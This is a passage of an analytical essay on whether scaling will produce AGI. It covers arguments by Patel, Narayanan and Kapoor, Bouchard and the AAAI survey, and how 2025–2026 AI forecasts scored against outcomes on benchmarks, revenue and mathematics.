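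Patel published a similar split in December 2023. He gave a 70% probability to scaling, better algorithms and better hardware together producing AGI by 2040, and 30% to large language models and anything like them failing. These outcomes don't quite cover every possibility, since the same methods could succeed in 2045. He also thought that a model with no reducible loss left could automate most cognitive work. He was unsure there would be enough data to get near that point, so he thought success would depend on synthetic data and on models learning from their own attempts. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers has since met part of that condition.

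*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* also includes a factor of this kind, a 60% chance that researchers will make all the necessary fundamental improvements to algorithms in time. It then allows for several further ways to fail. A commenter suspects it counts one risk twice, because a later step again allows for algorithms that take unrealistically long to work. Long chains of probabilities are prone to this error, and each repetition lowers the final figure.

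### From "virtually no chance" to a gap between kinds of task

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". They argued that scaling laws don't predict which new abilities will appear. If models can do only the kinds of task represented in their training data, more data stops helping once it adds no new kinds of task. They also pointed out that a trend can end for commercial reasons. Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s, when airlines began to care more about fuel.

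Patel's Believer had already answered much of this. Neural networks had acquired common sense and early reasoning after critics said they couldn't, so Believer saw no reason to expect a barrier at the particular step from mediocre to advanced reasoning. Believer also cited evidence that training a model on computer code makes it better at reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that the model learns something more general than the tasks in its data.

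Skeptic replied that the standard benchmarks of the time mostly tested memory. A typical question was who was president when Bill Clinton was born. Skeptic preferred SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software, and ARC, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. GPT-4 had solved only 1.7% of SWE-bench and Claude 2 had solved 4.8%. Progress since then has been large by Skeptic's own standard. Models now complete software tasks that take a person a day, and GPT-6 Astra can score close to perfect on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the ARC series.

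This progress counts against the stronger suspicion that models would soon run out of new things to learn. It doesn't contradict the claim about scaling alone, because developers also added reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis. In April 2025, their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" despite the enormous effects of both. By November 2026 they expected rapid improvement to continue. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. They take AI-driven AI research seriously and plan to measure it.

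They now think the weakness of current systems is open-ended work, and they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers.

80,000 Hours has collected evidence on both kinds of work. GDPval, an OpenAI test, uses well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions. In September 2025, the best models beat human professionals on about 40% of them. By July 2026, AI graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though human graders might have chosen it more often.

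Models do much worse at running something for months:

- In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine. The best models finish with around $10,000, while the test's makers think a good human player could earn more than $60,000.
- In Stockholm, an AI manager has run a real café, where it hired two baristas and arranged the electricity. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that can't cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.
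- AA-Briefcase sets a month's worth of office work, with thousands of disorganised files and conflicting demands. The best model completed every part of a task about 3% of the time.

These results confirm the gap but don't show that it is growing. 80,000 Hours points out that the two kinds of task have no common unit, so nobody can say whether models are improving faster at one than the other. On messy tasks, models have gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". Running a café is also a hard test, since most new cafés run by people close within a few years.

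The difference between checkable and messy tasks affects both q and the required scale. If skills learned on checkable tasks don't carry over to messy ones, a model could have far more effective compute than any estimate in the table requires and still be a poor manager.

### The researchers' survey

In the best-known poll on the question, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought success "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The accompanying report by senior researchers lists long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events among the abilities that current systems lack.

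That 76% is a share of people, so it can't be used as q. Someone who thinks success is unlikely might give it a 5% or a 40% chance. The question also doesn't specify how much a method can change before it no longer counts as a current approach. Reasoning models, for instance, could count as either scaling or a new idea.

The sample has limits too. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, so the figure for AGI may represent far fewer than 475 people. The study ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when reasoning models were new.

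There is already some evidence against another answer in the survey. About 62% of those who answered the question thought that at least half of a system would have to consist of symbolic techniques, which work by explicit rules and logic, for it to reason at a human level. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. 80,000 Hours reports that the model was an ordinary language model that reasoned in text, with no mathematical software and no special training for mathematics. The result concerns the kind of reasoning for which formal logic seemed most necessary, though one result in one subject doesn't refute the researchers' general claim.

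### Slow and inefficient learning

A different objection is that models will acquire many more skills without becoming generally intelligent. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little experience, and puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 below 0.1%.

Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, which first imitated human StarCraft players and then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have 23 years of practice. Even with this deliberately exaggerated estimate of human practice, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar. Some top players suspected that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because it repeatedly met the same few hundred opponents, who learned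 its weaknesses when it was no longer learning itself.

People who think scaling could work can reply that machine experience is cheap. Cotra estimates that all of AlphaStar's training cost only around $1 million. Where a computer can simulate the work, slow learning mainly makes training more expensive, and copies of a model can share what one of them learns.

The reply fails where nobody can simulate the work or record enough of it. Bouchard mentions psychotherapy, where privacy keeps recordings scarce even for teaching students, and confidential business negotiations. The reply also fails when the work changes faster than developers can retrain the model. Bouchard thinks nearly every occupation changes in this way, and research most of all.

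Patel's Believer also replies that people don't start from nothing, because evolution shaped their brains over hundreds of millions of years. But people can't have evolved to play StarCraft specifically, so they must inherit a general ability to learn new things, which Bouchard thinks models lack. This explains why people learn faster without showing that scaling will give models the same advantage.

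Skeptic gives the example of Copernicus. A child who learns that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, but a model has to be trained on the idea many times in many contexts. Believer expects larger models to learn more efficiently, and cites experiments in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after memorising its training data. Skeptic answers that such generalisation still takes orders of magnitude more training than a person needs.

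Some of Bouchard's supporting arguments have weakened. In November 2025 Bouchard could find no example of a language model producing a correct and novel idea in any scientific field, but the geometry result provided one six months later. Bouchard's claim that reinforcement learning would soon require more electricity than the world generates depends on Ord's million-fold estimate, which Epoch AI disputes. Bouchard's central argument, about learning speed, doesn't depend on either claim.

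The best evidence against it is indirect. Coding agents have succeeded without continual learning, which suggests that models need less of a person's learning ability than many experts had thought, at least in software. But 80,000 Hours lists efficient learning in unfamiliar situations among the abilities that may be crucial for general intelligence and hard to train with current methods. If that is right, q could be high even as scores on every benchmark keep rising.

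### How the forecasts have scored

It is too early to score forecasts of AGI's date, but many forecasts of the steps towards it can now be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of these forecasts, including his own.

| What was forecast | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd | 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
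| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters | 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
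| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers, median | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, but his two clear misses were also underestimates. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

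Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. He also misread low scores. On a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark can look almost flat shortly before scores climb steeply.

Both errors concern growth, and Cotra's largest known error was of the same kind. Forecasters repeatedly expected a fast trend to slow to its earlier rate. But the misses in Todd's review aren't independent, because a single change in the pace of progress contributed to most of them. A forecaster who now expects every trend to beat expectations is assuming that the next change will go in the same direction, even as the limits on money and chips get closer.

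The outcomes also come mostly from mathematics, software and sales. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Their record is therefore more useful for choosing the yearly growth to assume in a calculation than for estimating the scale required for a system that can do whole jobs.

Bolder forecasts have had mixed results. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence in 2027. In February, two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July. Todd estimates the pace at 70% to 90%, which makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he examined. It underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would earn $38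 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect a further delay because they think training compute and the number of researchers will grow more slowly, though this doesn't account for any help from AI.

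AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) finds a worse record for prominent public predictions. Five of the twelve it tracks had come due by August 2026, and only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four failures include predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

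The Ledger marks the most prominent predictions as right or wrong, whereas Todd asks how far off a forecast was. The Ledger marked as wrong a prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing 80% of the code its own staff merged, so for that company the forecast was too early rather than baseless. Todd found the same pattern among company leaders in general, as what they said would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months.
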